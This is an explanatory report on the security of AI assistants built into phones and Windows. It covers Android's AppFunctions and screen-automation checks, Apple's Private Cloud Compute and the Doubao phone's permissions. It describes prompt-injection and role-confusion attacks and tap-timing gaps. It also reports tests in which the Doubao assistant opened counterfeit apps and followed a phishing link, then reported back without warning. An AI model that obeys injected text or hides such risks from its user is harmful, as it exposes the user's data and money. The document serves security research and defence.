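# Security of AI assistants built into phones and operating systems, and how their flaws are disclosed

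## What a system-level assistant is and why its permissions matter

A system-level assistant is an AI assistant that the operating system or device maker gives permissions ordinary apps cannot get. They let it read what other apps show on the screen, tap and type in them, and call their functions. Google's Gemini works this way on recent Pixel and Samsung Galaxy phones. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts two assistants preinstalled by Chinese phone makers, Honor's YOYO and Vivo's Blue Heart, in the same class. These permissions matter because anyone who finds a way to steer the assistant can use it to operate the owner's apps.

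A chatbot app can answer the request "order my usual pizza" only with words. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How Google’s Gemini can order dinner and book your ride*, assistants traditionally responded to a request for food with a link, a suggestion or a list of restaurants, and the user did the ordering. The chatbot also has no record of which pizza is the usual one, because the order history is stored in the delivery app and one app cannot read another's data.

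To repeat a food order, a system-level assistant opens the delivery app itself, finds the last order, matches the restaurant and the size, fills the basket, checks the address and reaches the checkout page. At each step it captures the app's screen, works out what to press, and sends a tap, a swipe or typed text. This is called screen automation. Android Developers' *Android Computer Control* documents Android's version, which runs the apps on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software, so the assistant can work in the background.

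Google used a pizza order as an example when it announced the feature. McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, wrote that Gemini would alert the user before sensitive steps such as a purchase. Journalists who tried it reported similar behavior. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, wrote that Gemini got past a stray settings screen in the Indian delivery app Zomato, found the restaurant and the dish, chose the portion size, filled the cart and left the payment to the user. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, first had to approve each app in a pop-up, then had Gemini repeat a coffee order from a few weeks before, which took some back-and-forth.

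While using an app, the assistant sees whatever the app displays, such as a home address or past orders. 9to5Google found draft wording for Android's consent dialog that warns the assistant can "see and interact with other apps' screen content", even in the background.

### How Android keeps apps apart

Ordinary apps can do none of this, because Android treats each app as a separate user. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* describes how Android gives every app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. If app A tries to read app B's data, or to dial the phone without permission, it fails because its user ID lacks the privilege. To break out of this sandbox on a properly configured phone, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel.

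Permissions make exceptions to the rule, and Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, part of Google's documentation for app makers, explains who grants each kind:

- Normal permissions carry very little risk, and the system grants them when the user installs the app.
- Runtime permissions cover things like location, contacts and the microphone. The user sees a prompt and can refuse.
- Special permissions cover particularly powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps. Many of them appear as switches in the system settings.
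- Signature permissions go only to software signed with a key the platform or device maker trusts. The user has no say.

The last kind, the signature permission, depends on the certificate that every Android app carries. Only the holder of the matching private key can sign an app with that certificate, so it identifies the app's author. Android therefore grants a signature permission based on who made the app, regardless of the user's wishes. Originally, the app's certificate had to match that of the operating system or app that defined the permission. Android Developers' *Define a custom app permission* explains that, since Android 12, whoever defines the permission can also list other known signers. This lets a phone maker grant the permission to another company's assistant after the phone has left the factory.

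Much of a phone's software depends on permissions of this sort. Bayton's *System UI*, an entry in a catalogue of preinstalled apps, covers the Android component that draws the status bar and notifications. The largest version on record declares 367 permissions. Only 15 are the kind a user grants, while 171 are signature or system-level. These 171 include INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software send taps and key presses to other apps, and READ_FRAME_BUFFER, which lets it capture the screen. System UI is not an assistant, but an assistant needs those two abilities to place the pizza order, and an app from the store can't get them by prompting the user.

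### How an assistant gets across

Wu and colleagues found that third-party assistants such as Zhipu's AutoGLM rely mainly on Android's accessibility services, which were built for disabled users. An accessibility service, such as the screen reader TalkBack, receives the contents of the screen as a tree of text, buttons and lists. Android Developers' *Create an accessibility service* shows that it can then press those buttons, scroll, swipe, or go back a page. As a safeguard, the service starts only when the user explicitly turns it on in the device settings, according to Android Developers. That single approval can give the assistant access to nearly every app on the phone.

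Phone makers have signature permissions as well. Wu and colleagues took apart nine phone agents and found that system-level ones often call Android's internal input service directly, which produces touches that closely mimic a finger. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, describe the same design in the assistant on ByteDance's Doubao phone. Google's own framework adds a consent dialog for each app on top of the privileged permission, which is a real difference: the maker's signature gets the assistant as far as the question, and the user still has to answer it. (Many research prototypes use neither route. They drive the phone from a computer through Android's debugging connection, which matters when one asks how far their results carry over to products.)

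Structured app access lets an assistant use an app without going through its screen. An app's developer declares functions that assistants may call, such as "create note" or "send message", and Android keeps an index of them. The assistant picks a function, fills in the details and gets a result back. Android's version is called AppFunctions, and Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* states that a caller must hold the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission. A pizza app could offer a "reorder" function that returns the price, and the assistant would never see the rest of the app.

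This is the narrowest of the routes, but it works only in apps whose developers have programmed it. McCullough presents screen automation as the way to reach all the other apps. This narrower route still exposes the assistant to text written by other people. In one of Google's examples, the assistant has to read an email from Lisa to find a noodle recipe and put the ingredients on a shopping list.

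### Three ways to misdirect an assistant

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an assistant reads, such as a message or a web page, so that the assistant follows them. In an example from David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the reader to approve it for interview. When a recruiter asks a language model to score the CV, the model approves it.

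A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone tricks into using them for a person or program that lacks them. For example, a free game without permission to send text messages could show words on the screen that lead the assistant, which has that permission, to send one.

The check-to-use gap is the time between an assistant looking at the screen and its tap landing, during which the screen can change. In an example from *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026), while an assistant is deciding to tap the new-note button in a notes app, the notes app brings a shopping app to the front, and the tap lands on "Purchase". The paper reports gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds in six open-source Android agents. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports an average gap of 6.51 seconds over ten desktop tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Faster models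 would shorten the gap, but taps could still land in the wrong app because Android delivers a tap to whatever is at those coordinates, and the agents never check which app received it.

The terms overlap because a successful injection usually turns the assistant into a confused deputy. A tap that lands in the wrong app usually does too. The difference matters for defence because a model better at spotting hostile text would still have made the purchase in the shopping case. Nobody had deceived the model, which made a sensible decision about a screen that was no longer displayed.

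### Why a model obeys text it should only read

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the messages and screens it has collected as one sequence, from which it predicts the next piece of text. David C contrasts this with database software, which attackers once exploited by entering commands into web forms. Programmers fixed that flaw by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database could never run the input as a command. A language model has no such internal separation to enforce.

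Developers label each passage with its source and train the model to rank the user's words above those of a web page. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why that fails. They built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which source the model is treating a passage as coming from. They trained the classifiers on identical text under different labels so that the classifiers would learn only the effect of the labels. Style outweighed the label when they put a passage written like the model's own reasoning under the user's label. The classifiers gave it an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being the user's words.

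The confusion that the classifiers measured also predicted behaviour. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers found the least confusion and 70% where they found the most. In a separate test on OpenAI models from 2025, plain hidden commands succeeded 0 to 2% of the time, except on one small model, where the rate was 26%. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's reasoning, the rates rose to between 56 and 70%. Newer models may well resist this trick, but the result suggests that the earlier resistance came from familiarity with known attacks, and attackers can write unfamiliar ones.

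*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The proof rules out a guarantee but does not measure how often attacks on a phone will work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even separation would not be enough, because hostile data can do harm without containing any instructions. An assistant that ignores every command in an email may still copy a false account number from it into a payment form.

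In a chatbot with no tools, a successful injection produces a bad answer, which the user can ignore. When the same model operates a phone, its output becomes taps and function calls. The sandbox doesn't help, because the assistant has the permissions it is using. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and limiting those tools with ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement. Stopping before the payment page is such a limit if something other than the model enforces it. David C also cites a stricter rule from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model is processing someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This would severely restrict a phone assistant, which could no longer send a message if it had just read one from a stranger.

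### Who might attack

An attacker who sends messages remotely doesn't need anything installed on the phone, but does need to put text where the assistant will read it, such as in an email, chat message or calendar invitation. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research in which an emailed invitation was enough to locate the victim, extract data and turn on a boiler. The attacker cannot see the screen and has to wait until the user makes a request that causes the assistant to read the text.

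A malicious app on the same device is better placed, since it can draw on the screen and time its actions, but the user must first install it. Wu and colleagues assume an innocent-looking app that may have persuaded the user to let it draw over other apps. Qian and colleagues assume an app with no dangerous permissions, which makes their attack more worrying.

The person holding a phone may be a thief, a colleague or a jealous partner, so security depends on how much the assistant will do without proof of who is asking, especially when the phone is locked. Android Authority found in Android's code that an automation session can begin only on an unlocked phone, but that the session's virtual display can stay unlocked and usable after the phone locks.

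Someone who controls the assistant's cloud service, whether an intruder, a dishonest employee or the operator itself, does not need to trick the model. Many assistants send screenshots to a server and receive instructions back, so this attacker could read the screenshots and send forged instructions. People may see the screenshots even in normal operation. According to Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps*, a test version of Google's app told users that trained reviewers look at screenshots if a setting for keeping activity is on, and advised them not to enter login or payment details in Gemini chats.

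### How researchers report flaws and test assistants

Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the vendor and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A CVE identifier is the public catalogue number of a known vulnerability, which lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Wu and colleagues reported their findings privately, and two phone makers had acknowledged them by the time the paper appeared.

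Evidence about these assistants comes from four kinds of work. Published designs and source code show which permissions exist and what checks the vendor intended, though a phone maker may configure its own devices differently. Researchers can take apart the software on a shipped phone to establish what a particular assistant is allowed to do, but not whether an attacker could make it do so. A successful attack on a live assistant shows that this is possible for one version on one date, but the vendor may change the model or its filters on the server the following week. A single success also doesn't show how often the attack would work. Measuring that requires controlled experiments with many repeated trials under fixed conditions. Most of these experiments use open-source agents because researchers can run and alter them freely, but such agents often lack the consent dialogs and payment stops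 of a commercial product.

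## What published designs and source code show

Google publishes the source code of Android's core, so anyone can read the checks that control an assistant's access to other apps on a phone. In March 2026, a programmer who writes as utzcoz published a detailed analysis of the code, covering AppFunctions, Android's version of structured app access, and ComputerControl, its framework for screen automation. Google has since released Android 17 and documented a follow-up, version 37.2, and some of the details have changed.

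Much of this code was controlled by feature flags, which let Google ship a feature turned off and turn it on later. The source code shows what a phone does when a flag is on, but not which phones have it on.

### One function call, check by check

An assistant cannot call a function in the pizza app directly. It passes the request to the system server, the privileged process that runs most of Android's services. According to aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, another reading of the source, the app's side rejects any caller except the system server, so an assistant can't go around the checks. utzcoz gives them in this order:

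1. The system compares the user ID of the calling process with the app name in the request, so that a game cannot pose as Gemini. It also checks whether the caller may act for another user of the same phone.
2. It looks up the employer's policy, if the phone has one.
3. It checks that the caller holds the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission and has access to this particular app.
4. It checks that the function is on, since an app can switch its own functions off one at a time.
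5. It starts the app's function service, delivers the request and passes the answer back.
6. It adds an entry to an access history.

The third check is the main restriction, and it relies more on a list of approved assistants than on a permission. In utzcoz's reading, the permission, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS, is a normal one, the kind Android grants when the user installs an app. The list keeps out unapproved apps, such as a random game. Each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so a copy of Gemini signed by someone else would fail. One entry, for Android's command-line shell, is fixed in the code. Others come from a configuration that Android can update on phones already in use, and from a setting that a developer can change over a debugging connection. Whoever controls the configuration can therefore approve a new assistant without a new version of Android. The permission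 may be stricter on some phones, because MingWei's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* changed its level behind a feature flag.

An approved assistant still needs access to each app. For each pair of assistant and app, Android records whether the system granted access in advance and whether the user or an administrator allowed or refused it. The user's choice overrides the administrator's. An advance grant applies as long as neither the user nor an administrator has refused access. In March, these controls were behind a separate feature flag.

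Version 37.2 makes the user's role clearer, but its default is permissive. Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager* describes a property that developers set to declare that their app supports user control. If a developer hasn't set it, Android gives the assistant "always allow" access when the app is installed. The user can restrict this access later in the settings, but has to know the option exists. Google describes this as a compatibility measure and says a future release will ignore the property.

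For apps that support user control, an assistant opens a session naming the apps it will use, and Android asks the user for consent if needed. Android Developers' *AppInteractionSession* explains that consent can last as long as the session, so the user isn't asked again if the assistant returns to the pizza app in the same conversation. The session closes automatically after a maximum time. The consent covers the app rather than a particular action, so if the assistant reads a hostile message partway through the session, its next call to the pizza app goes ahead under the same consent.

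The pizza app can't make up for this by accepting requests only from certain assistants. It used to receive the calling assistant's name and certificate with each request. Since Android 17, according to Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions*, the name arrives empty and the certificate unknown. Google had already advised developers to treat all callers alike, so that functions behave predictably. Now only Android and the user decide who may call the app.

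Android keeps the access history for seven days. It records the assistant, the app, the time, the duration and the type of interaction, such as a user's query or a scheduled task, but the published list of fields does not include the function's name or its arguments. A user could learn that Gemini used a pizza app at 19:04, but not whether it read old orders or placed a new one. The assistant supplies the type of interaction in its request, so a call triggered by a hidden instruction would probably appear as the user's own query.

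### Opening a screen-automation session

ComputerControl has stricter access rules, which makes sense because the assistant can see and press anything an app displays. An assistant needs the ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission, which Android grants only to apps whose certificates are listed in the phone's configuration. The public code archive of the e Foundation, which makes a variant of Android, preserves the change that introduced the permission under an earlier name. Android Developers describes the framework as open to assistants preinstalled by the phone maker.

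The permission lets the assistant request a session. Android then shows the user a dialog with three choices: allow once, always allow, or don't allow. No virtual display exists yet, so the assistant has no screen on which to press "Allow" itself. 9to5Google found the matching setting, called "Screen automation", in a test version of Android 16 on the Pixel 10. The default was "Ask every time".

A malicious app might try to trick the user into pressing the button in the consent dialog by covering the dialog with a harmless picture. Android counters this with touch filtering, which discards taps on a window that another app is covering. The Android Open Source Project code for Android 17 includes the consent dialog with touch filtering and a warning screen about launching apps during automation. In March the dialog and the warning each had their own feature flag, so their inclusion in the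 released code is progress, though it doesn't prove that every phone shows them.

After consent, Android starts a session only if the phone is unlocked. It also limits how many sessions can run at once. The March code allowed five, with a note from the e Foundation's archive that the number should become configurable. Google's current guide gives a limit of one active session, which may name up to six apps and uses them one after another, making it easier for a user to supervise.

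Android then creates the virtual display and attaches a software touchscreen, keyboard and direction pad. It turns off animations, hides the on-screen keyboard and stops the display from taking focus from what the user is doing. If the assistant's process dies, the session closes.

The list of apps matters most for security, and Android's rules for it have changed over time. Under the oldest policy, an assistant with a session could operate every app except the permission controller, which shows Android's permission prompts. An assistant that could press buttons there could grant permissions to other apps. *Update ComputerControl Activity policy* (Ramin) added a rule that only the apps named at the start may open, and put it behind a flag for a strict policy. *Allow launching applications not pre-declared in ComputerControlSession* (Komsiyski) then loosened that rule. Even under the strict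 policy, an assistant could now launch an app it had not named, and Android would add the app to the permitted set when it launched.

Komsiyski called this a temporary measure until Android could ask for consent app by app. Google's current guide describes a dialog the first time an assistant uses an app, which suggests that Android can now do this. However, the guide doesn't say when the change was made or whether Google has removed the temporary measure. A fixed list limits the damage when someone misleads the assistant, but a list that the assistant can extend protects only against its mistakes about which app is open.

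### The pizza order by both routes

Suppose the delivery company declares three functions for the pizza order: one finds past orders, one fills the basket and one places the order. The assistant would receive quite different information on the two routes.

| Step | Through functions | Through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Names and descriptions of available functions | Nothing until the user consents, then an empty display |
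| Open the app | No screen at all | The home page, with the user's address, offers and advertisements |
| Find the usual order | The fields the developer returns, such as restaurant, dish, size and price | The order history, including orders unrelated to this one |
| Fill the basket | The contents and the total | The basket, plus any pop-up suggesting extras |
| Check out | A confirmation or an error | The address, the total and whatever the app shows of the saved card |

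The function route reveals less and gives an attacker fewer places to hide instructions, but some remain. If the result includes a restaurant's message to its customers, the assistant reads that too. The assistant chooses a function by reading descriptions that developers write as comments in their own code. A dishonest developer could put instructions in these comments, and the assistant would read them before calling any function.

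Since Android 17, developers can tie a function to a specific screen. The pizza company, for example, could let assistants call its ordering function only while its checkout page is open. But none of Android's six checks tests whether a function spends money. The assistant can ask the user before it calls the function, and the app can require its own confirmation, but Android delivers the request even if neither does.

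On the screen route, the framework signals when the screen has settled, but utzcoz found that it uses a timer instead of checking the screen. It waits 2 seconds after a tap or typed text, 2.5 after a swipe and 3 after launching an app. An assistant that relied on the signal would wait at least 13 seconds during an order with one launch and five taps. The programmers had marked the timer as temporary.

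The command for a tap contains only a pair of coordinates. Nothing in it ties the tap to the screenshot the assistant based it on, so this design also has the check-to-use gap. The list of apps does prevent one version of the attack. In Qian and colleagues' example of the misdirected purchase, Android's strict policy would block the shopping app unless the assistant had named or launched it. A pop-up that appears inside the pizza app just before the tap lands would still work.

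The two routes share no code, according to utzcoz, and each has its own permission and consent. In the March design, then, refusing Gemini access to the pizza app's functions did not stop it from operating the app's screen. The new settings pages described in Android Developers' *AppInteractionManager* show which assistants can reach which apps, and let the user change that access from either the assistant's side or the app's. The documentation links these pages to function calls and doesn't mention the virtual display. A single refusal covering both routes would be easier to understand.

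### Google's guarantees beside the code

Google calls its newer assistant features Gemini Intelligence. The Next Web's *Google rolls out Android 17 with Gemini Intelligence* reported that they would reach select flagship phones in the summer of 2026. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* sets out the company's security promises for these features. Some of the promises have a clear counterpart in Android's published code, while others depend on Gemini.

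| Google's guarantee | What the published code contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini starts a task only when told to | A session starts when the assistant requests one; no check for a user's command | Depends on Gemini |
| Gemini works only in permitted apps | Consent dialog and strict app policy | Flagged in March; dialog present in Android 17 |
| The user confirms purchases | A way to hand the screen back to the user; no detection of purchases | Depends on Gemini |
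| The user can watch progress | A live copy of the virtual display, which the user can take over | Present in March |
| The user can review past activity | A seven-day history of function calls | Dashboard in beta in August |

Users will care most about the purchase guarantee, but it has the least support in the public code. Google says Gemini is "designed to require user confirmation before making purchases". Android lets the assistant return the app to the user's own screen at any time, and Google's guide recommends doing this to confirm transactions. But the assistant itself has to recognise the checkout page and stop, because Android handles a tap on "Place order" the same way as a tap on "Show menu".

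Google may well enforce Gemini's stop before payment with ordinary software in the app or on its servers, where outsiders can't read it. In that case, a misled model could not skip the stop. If the model alone decides, the stop is only as reliable as the model's resistance to hostile text. Journalists saw Gemini stop and leave payment to them at the end of an order, but that was normal use and is only weak evidence that the stop would work during an attack.

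The promise of visibility is better supported. Google states that a notification the user cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen during automation. The live view mirrors the virtual display, and when the user takes control, touches on the mirror go through to the app. These features protect only a user who is watching, though, and apps run in the background so that the user can do something else. Function calls don't give the user a screen to watch at all.

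Google promised to extend Android's Privacy Dashboard to show which assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used. On 31 August 2026, Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* reported a dashboard for AI agents in a test version of Android. utzcoz's analysis describes a stored history only for function calls. For screen automation, it describes live tracking, which lets the home screen mark the apps an assistant is using.

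Google had not yet delivered on its other promises. It was "building new safeguards" in Android against prompt injection. It compared them to those in the Chrome browser but did not explain how they would work. Settings for turning on automation app by app were due later in the year. Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2026) listed pages for managing each assistant's access to each app as new on 28 August, and these look like part of that work.

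utzcoz found that in the March code, AppFunctions checked the policy set by an employer's administrators, but the other route, ComputerControl, had no connection to it. Where such a policy applies, it is a more dependable limit than a consent dialog because nobody has to judge each request as it appears.

AppFunctions is still unfinished. Google calls it experimental in its overview and opens the full system to only some apps and assistants. Android Developers' *Android 17 is Here* still described the AppFunctions programming library as an alpha version. In practice, most apps can therefore choose only between screen automation, which gives the assistant a wide view of what is on screen, and no assistant at all.

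### Apple: declared actions and inspectable servers

Apple's counterpart to AppFunctions is App Intents, a framework that lets developers declare actions for Siri, the Shortcuts app and the system's search to run. As on Android, the assistant receives the data the developer chose to return. A developer can require the user to unlock the phone before an action runs and to confirm the action before it finishes. A pizza company could therefore make the ordering action itself stop for confirmation before payment. A model following a hidden instruction could still start the action, but it could not confirm for the user if the app waits for a person to press the button.

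Apple runs some of its models on the device and others on its servers. The on-device model that Apple described in 2025 had about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, which is small enough to run on a phone. When a request needs a larger model, the phone can send it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers designed so that even Apple's staff cannot read the data processed there.

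Apple's security engineers described the design of Private Cloud Compute, the company's cloud system for AI requests, in June 2024. The phone encrypts each request for specific servers, and only for those that can prove which software they are running. That proof must match an entry in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove them without detection. The servers delete the request after answering and have no tools that let administrators look inside while they run. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard to pick out one person's requests and steer them to a compromised machine.

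Outsiders can test much of this. In October 2024 Apple released a security guide, source code for some components, and a virtual environment in which researchers can run the server software on a Mac. It also offered up to $1 million for an attack that ran arbitrary code on the servers with full privileges. The log matters more than the reward, because phones would refuse to send requests to a server running software that wasn't in it. If Apple added secret software to the log, researchers could see that it existed.

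These protections address an attacker who controls the assistant's cloud service. They do not stop hidden instructions in an email, because the server still runs the model on the email while keeping it private. The model's response can reach the phone without being exposed and still cause Siri to call the wrong action.

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models, including those for a more personal Siri, on Google's Gemini models. They said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. Privacy in iOS 27's Siri therefore depends less on who made the model than on which machine handles each request. The published guarantees apply to Private Cloud Compute and don't cover requests that the user sends on to another company's chatbot.

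### Windows: a separate account for the agent

Windows restricts ordinary desktop programs less than Android restricts apps. A desktop program usually runs with all the rights of the person who opened it, so it can read most of that person's files without asking. An AI agent that ran the same way would have the same access.

In late 2025, Microsoft began testing a design that gives each agent its own Windows account. The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate session with its own desktop, while the user continues working in the main one. Windows can then apply its existing file permissions to the agent as it would to another user, and can record the agent's actions separately from the user's. The design resembles Android's virtual display, but the account also limits which files the agent can open. An agent ordering pizza in a browser there would see the web page and its own desktop,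 and would not need the user's documents.

The preview was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Microsoft first described agents as having access to common folders such as Documents and Downloads. It later added a consent prompt that let users always allow access, be asked each time, or never allow it. Malicious text in a document could still misdirect an agent that had permission to read that document.

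Microsoft's support page for the preview was unusually direct about that risk. It warned that "cross-prompt injection", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection, could lead to stolen data or installed malware, and advised people to turn the feature on only if they understood the security implications. A separate account reduces the damage such an attack can do, because the agent can reach less, but it doesn't make the injection any less likely to work.

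In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots so that users can search for things they have seen. Microsoft presented keeping the screenshots on the computer as the main protection. Researchers who examined early versions found that text extracted from the screenshots was stored in an ordinary database that other software running under the user's account could read. Malware could therefore have copied months of this text at once, without monitoring the screen itself.

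Microsoft postponed the release of Recall and redesigned it. The version it described in September 2024 was optional, encrypted the screenshots, and kept the keys and the processing in a protected area of memory, separate from the rest of Windows. Users had to prove they were present with a face, fingerprint or PIN before searching. Recall reached general release in April 2025. It only took screenshots and could not press anything, so its lesson for assistants is limited to the data they collect. Keeping screenshots on the device does little to protect them if every program on it can open them.

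### What the code and documents leave open

None of these designs determines what the model will do. Android's source code can show that Gemini is allowed to tap in a pizza app but not in the permission controller. Whether Gemini follows an instruction hidden in a restaurant's description depends on its training, and Google can change the model without changing Android. The same applies to Siri and to agents on Windows.

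Server-side checks are equally hard to judge from outside. According to Google's guide, an assistant may restrict the apps it automates. Those restrictions, like filters for hostile text and the rule about purchases, can be implemented in the assistant or on a server instead of in Android. Someone reading the public code can't tell how well these checks work or whether Google later weakens them. Apple's servers are a partial exception because researchers can compare the software with the public log. This lets them learn how the system handles a request, but not how the model will answer every one.

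Phone makers choose which assistants to preinstall. They can also ship files that grant an assistant access to chosen apps in advance, and they can modify Android itself. The assistants that Wu and colleagues analyzed often sent touches through Android's internal input service, where ComputerControl's consent dialog and list of apps do not necessarily apply. Determining which route a phone's assistant takes requires examining the software on that phone.

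## What inspection of shipped phones has found

Outsiders have examined the nubia M153, an Android phone from the Chinese company ZTE that comes with the Doubao Mobile Assistant. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, based the assistant on its Doubao AI model. Lv, Li and Zheng reported in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that the phone went on sale on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495), and only to developers and people in the industry. Within three days, technicians pointed out that the assistant held INJECT_EVENTS, the signature permission for sending taps to other apps.

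Zou and colleagues published a fuller account in February 2026. They listed the permissions of the assistant's components and then ran black-box tests, giving the assistant tasks and watching what it did without seeing inside the model or ByteDance's servers. The paper includes screenshots of each test but not the number of attempts, so each result may come from a single try. They chose Doubao because it is capable and closely tied to the operating system, and they say it is not uniquely insecure.

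### What each component may do

| Component | Permissions | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kernel | SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | Draw over other apps; read shared files |
| Assistant | RECORD_AUDIO, READ_SECURE_SETTINGS, QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES | Use the microphone; read system settings; list the installed apps |
| AutoAction | READ_FRAME_BUFFER | Capture the screen |
| AutoAction | CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT | Create a virtual display that can show protected windows |
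| AutoAction | INJECT_EVENTS | Send taps, swipes and key presses to other apps |
| AutoAction | REAL_GET_TASKS, REORDER_TASKS, REMOVE_TASKS | See which apps are running, bring one to the front, close one |

The AI Kernel and the Assistant mostly hold permissions that an app from the app store could also get. For example, a voice recorder requests microphone access, and a chat app may request permission to float a bubble over other apps. The AI Kernel's two permissions allow it to draw over other apps and read files. Zou and colleagues describe them as a capability for persistent background surveillance, which is a strong interpretation of what they allow.

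AutoAction, the component that operates other apps, has far more powerful permissions. READ_FRAME_BUFFER lets it read the frame buffer, the memory that holds the finished picture before it reaches the display. According to a comment in the Android source code, preserved in the e Foundation's archive, this permission allows screenshots and is not for third-party apps. INJECT_EVENTS then lets AutoAction tap anything in that picture. Zou and colleagues note that the app receiving a tap cannot distinguish the assistant's taps from a person's, because Android gives an assistant no means of proving its identity to other apps. An app's defences against malware may therefore treat the assistant as malware, and WeChat and several banking apps blocked it.

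ByteDance replied that no hacking was involved. According to Yicai's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, the company acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS is a system-level permission and said the assistant uses it only with the user's explicit consent. But software that holds the permission can send taps at any time without that consent, so users depend on ByteDance's own code to request it first. Under Google's ComputerControl framework, Android requests the user's consent instead.

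Sohu Tech Products' *Inside the AI Phone* summarises what a creator on the Chinese video site Bilibili found by inspecting how the phone carries out a task. AutoAction opens a virtual display with the same resolution as the real screen. Every 3 to 5 seconds it sends a picture of about 250 kilobytes to a ByteDance server. The server works out the next step and returns a command of about one kilobyte, which names one of seven actions, such as opening an app, tapping, swiping or typing.

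This is a second-hand account of one person's measurements, though it agrees with Zou and colleagues about the permissions and the virtual display. Zou and colleagues found that the standard version of the assistant averaged about 441 seconds per task on a set of routine tasks. At the creator's rate, the assistant would send 90 to 150 pictures, or 22 to 37 megabytes, during a task of that length. The pictures could include anything that appeared in the app during those seven minutes.

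AutoAction's permissions let it do what the owner can do by hand, but not alter the kernel or open another app's private files. Taking over the assistant would therefore not strictly amount to taking over the whole device, as Zou and colleagues conclude it would. For most owners the difference would be small, since their apps display nearly everything worth stealing.

### Can the assistant see protected screens?

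An app can mark a window as sensitive with the FLAG_SECURE setting. Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities* explains that Android then prevents screenshots of the window and keeps it off non-secure displays, such as a television. The guide recommends the flag for apps such as password managers and banking apps.

The evidence on whether this flag stops the Doubao assistant appears to conflict. In their list of permissions, Zou and colleagues write that AutoAction can "capture secure screens" because it holds CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT. But when they tested the assistant on a protected page, it could not see the page, and an alert reported that the screenshot had failed.

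A Chinese developer's article, Jishuzhan's *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*, suggests how both can be true. A program that creates a virtual display can make it ordinary or secure. An ordinary display shows a blank area in place of a protected window, while a secure one shows the window. Only software with the CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT permission may create a secure display, and the permission has no effect until the software creates one.

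The developer demonstrated this with scrcpy, a tool that mirrors a phone's screen on a computer. The settings page for choosing an unlock pattern appeared black on an ordinary virtual display but was visible on a secure one. The demonstration did not involve the Doubao phone. AutoAction may have been using an ordinary display when Zou and colleagues tested it, or ByteDance may have restricted it by then. China Daily (2025) reported that on 5 December, four days after the launch, the company announced changes to the assistant's abilities in certain scenarios.

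The test is good evidence that the version on that phone respected the flag, but much weaker evidence about later versions. As long as AutoAction holds the permission, an update could make it create a secure display without Android prompting the user.

Reports from owners do not settle whether the assistant reads protected screens either. In March 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a video, since removed, from the Chinese social network RedNote. In it, a user found their bank balance visible on the Doubao phone and on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. The security research company DARKNAVY, which also analysed the phone, pointed out that not all developers use the flag, so sensitive data can appear in the pictures that go to the cloud, according to the summary of its report in PT Security's *AI‑powered smartphone* (2026). The bank may simply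 have left its balance page unmarked, in which case the assistant could have captured it without any special display.

### Counterfeit apps and a link in an email

When Zou and colleagues put counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail on the phone and asked the assistant to open those apps, it opened the counterfeits. The assistant identifies an app by its icon, on-screen text, package name (Android's internal name for it) or a link that opens it, and does not check the app's certificate.

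Two apps on one phone cannot share a package name, so a fake Gmail installed beside the real one needs a slightly different package name. An assistant that identifies apps by their icons will miss the difference, as many people would. Android already uses certificates to recognise approved assistants. ByteDance could have the phone check a well-known app's certificate against the genuine one before the assistant opens the app, and this check would not depend on the model. The attacker must also get the fake app onto the phone, so the risk is smaller for people who install apps only from an official store.

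The phishing test needed only an email containing a link labelled "Open in Sheets". When the user asked the assistant to check a recently received message, it opened the email and pressed the link. The link failed to open inside the mail app, so the assistant opened a browser, returned to the email to copy the address, and entered it in the browser. It then reported the result to the user without warning them about the site.

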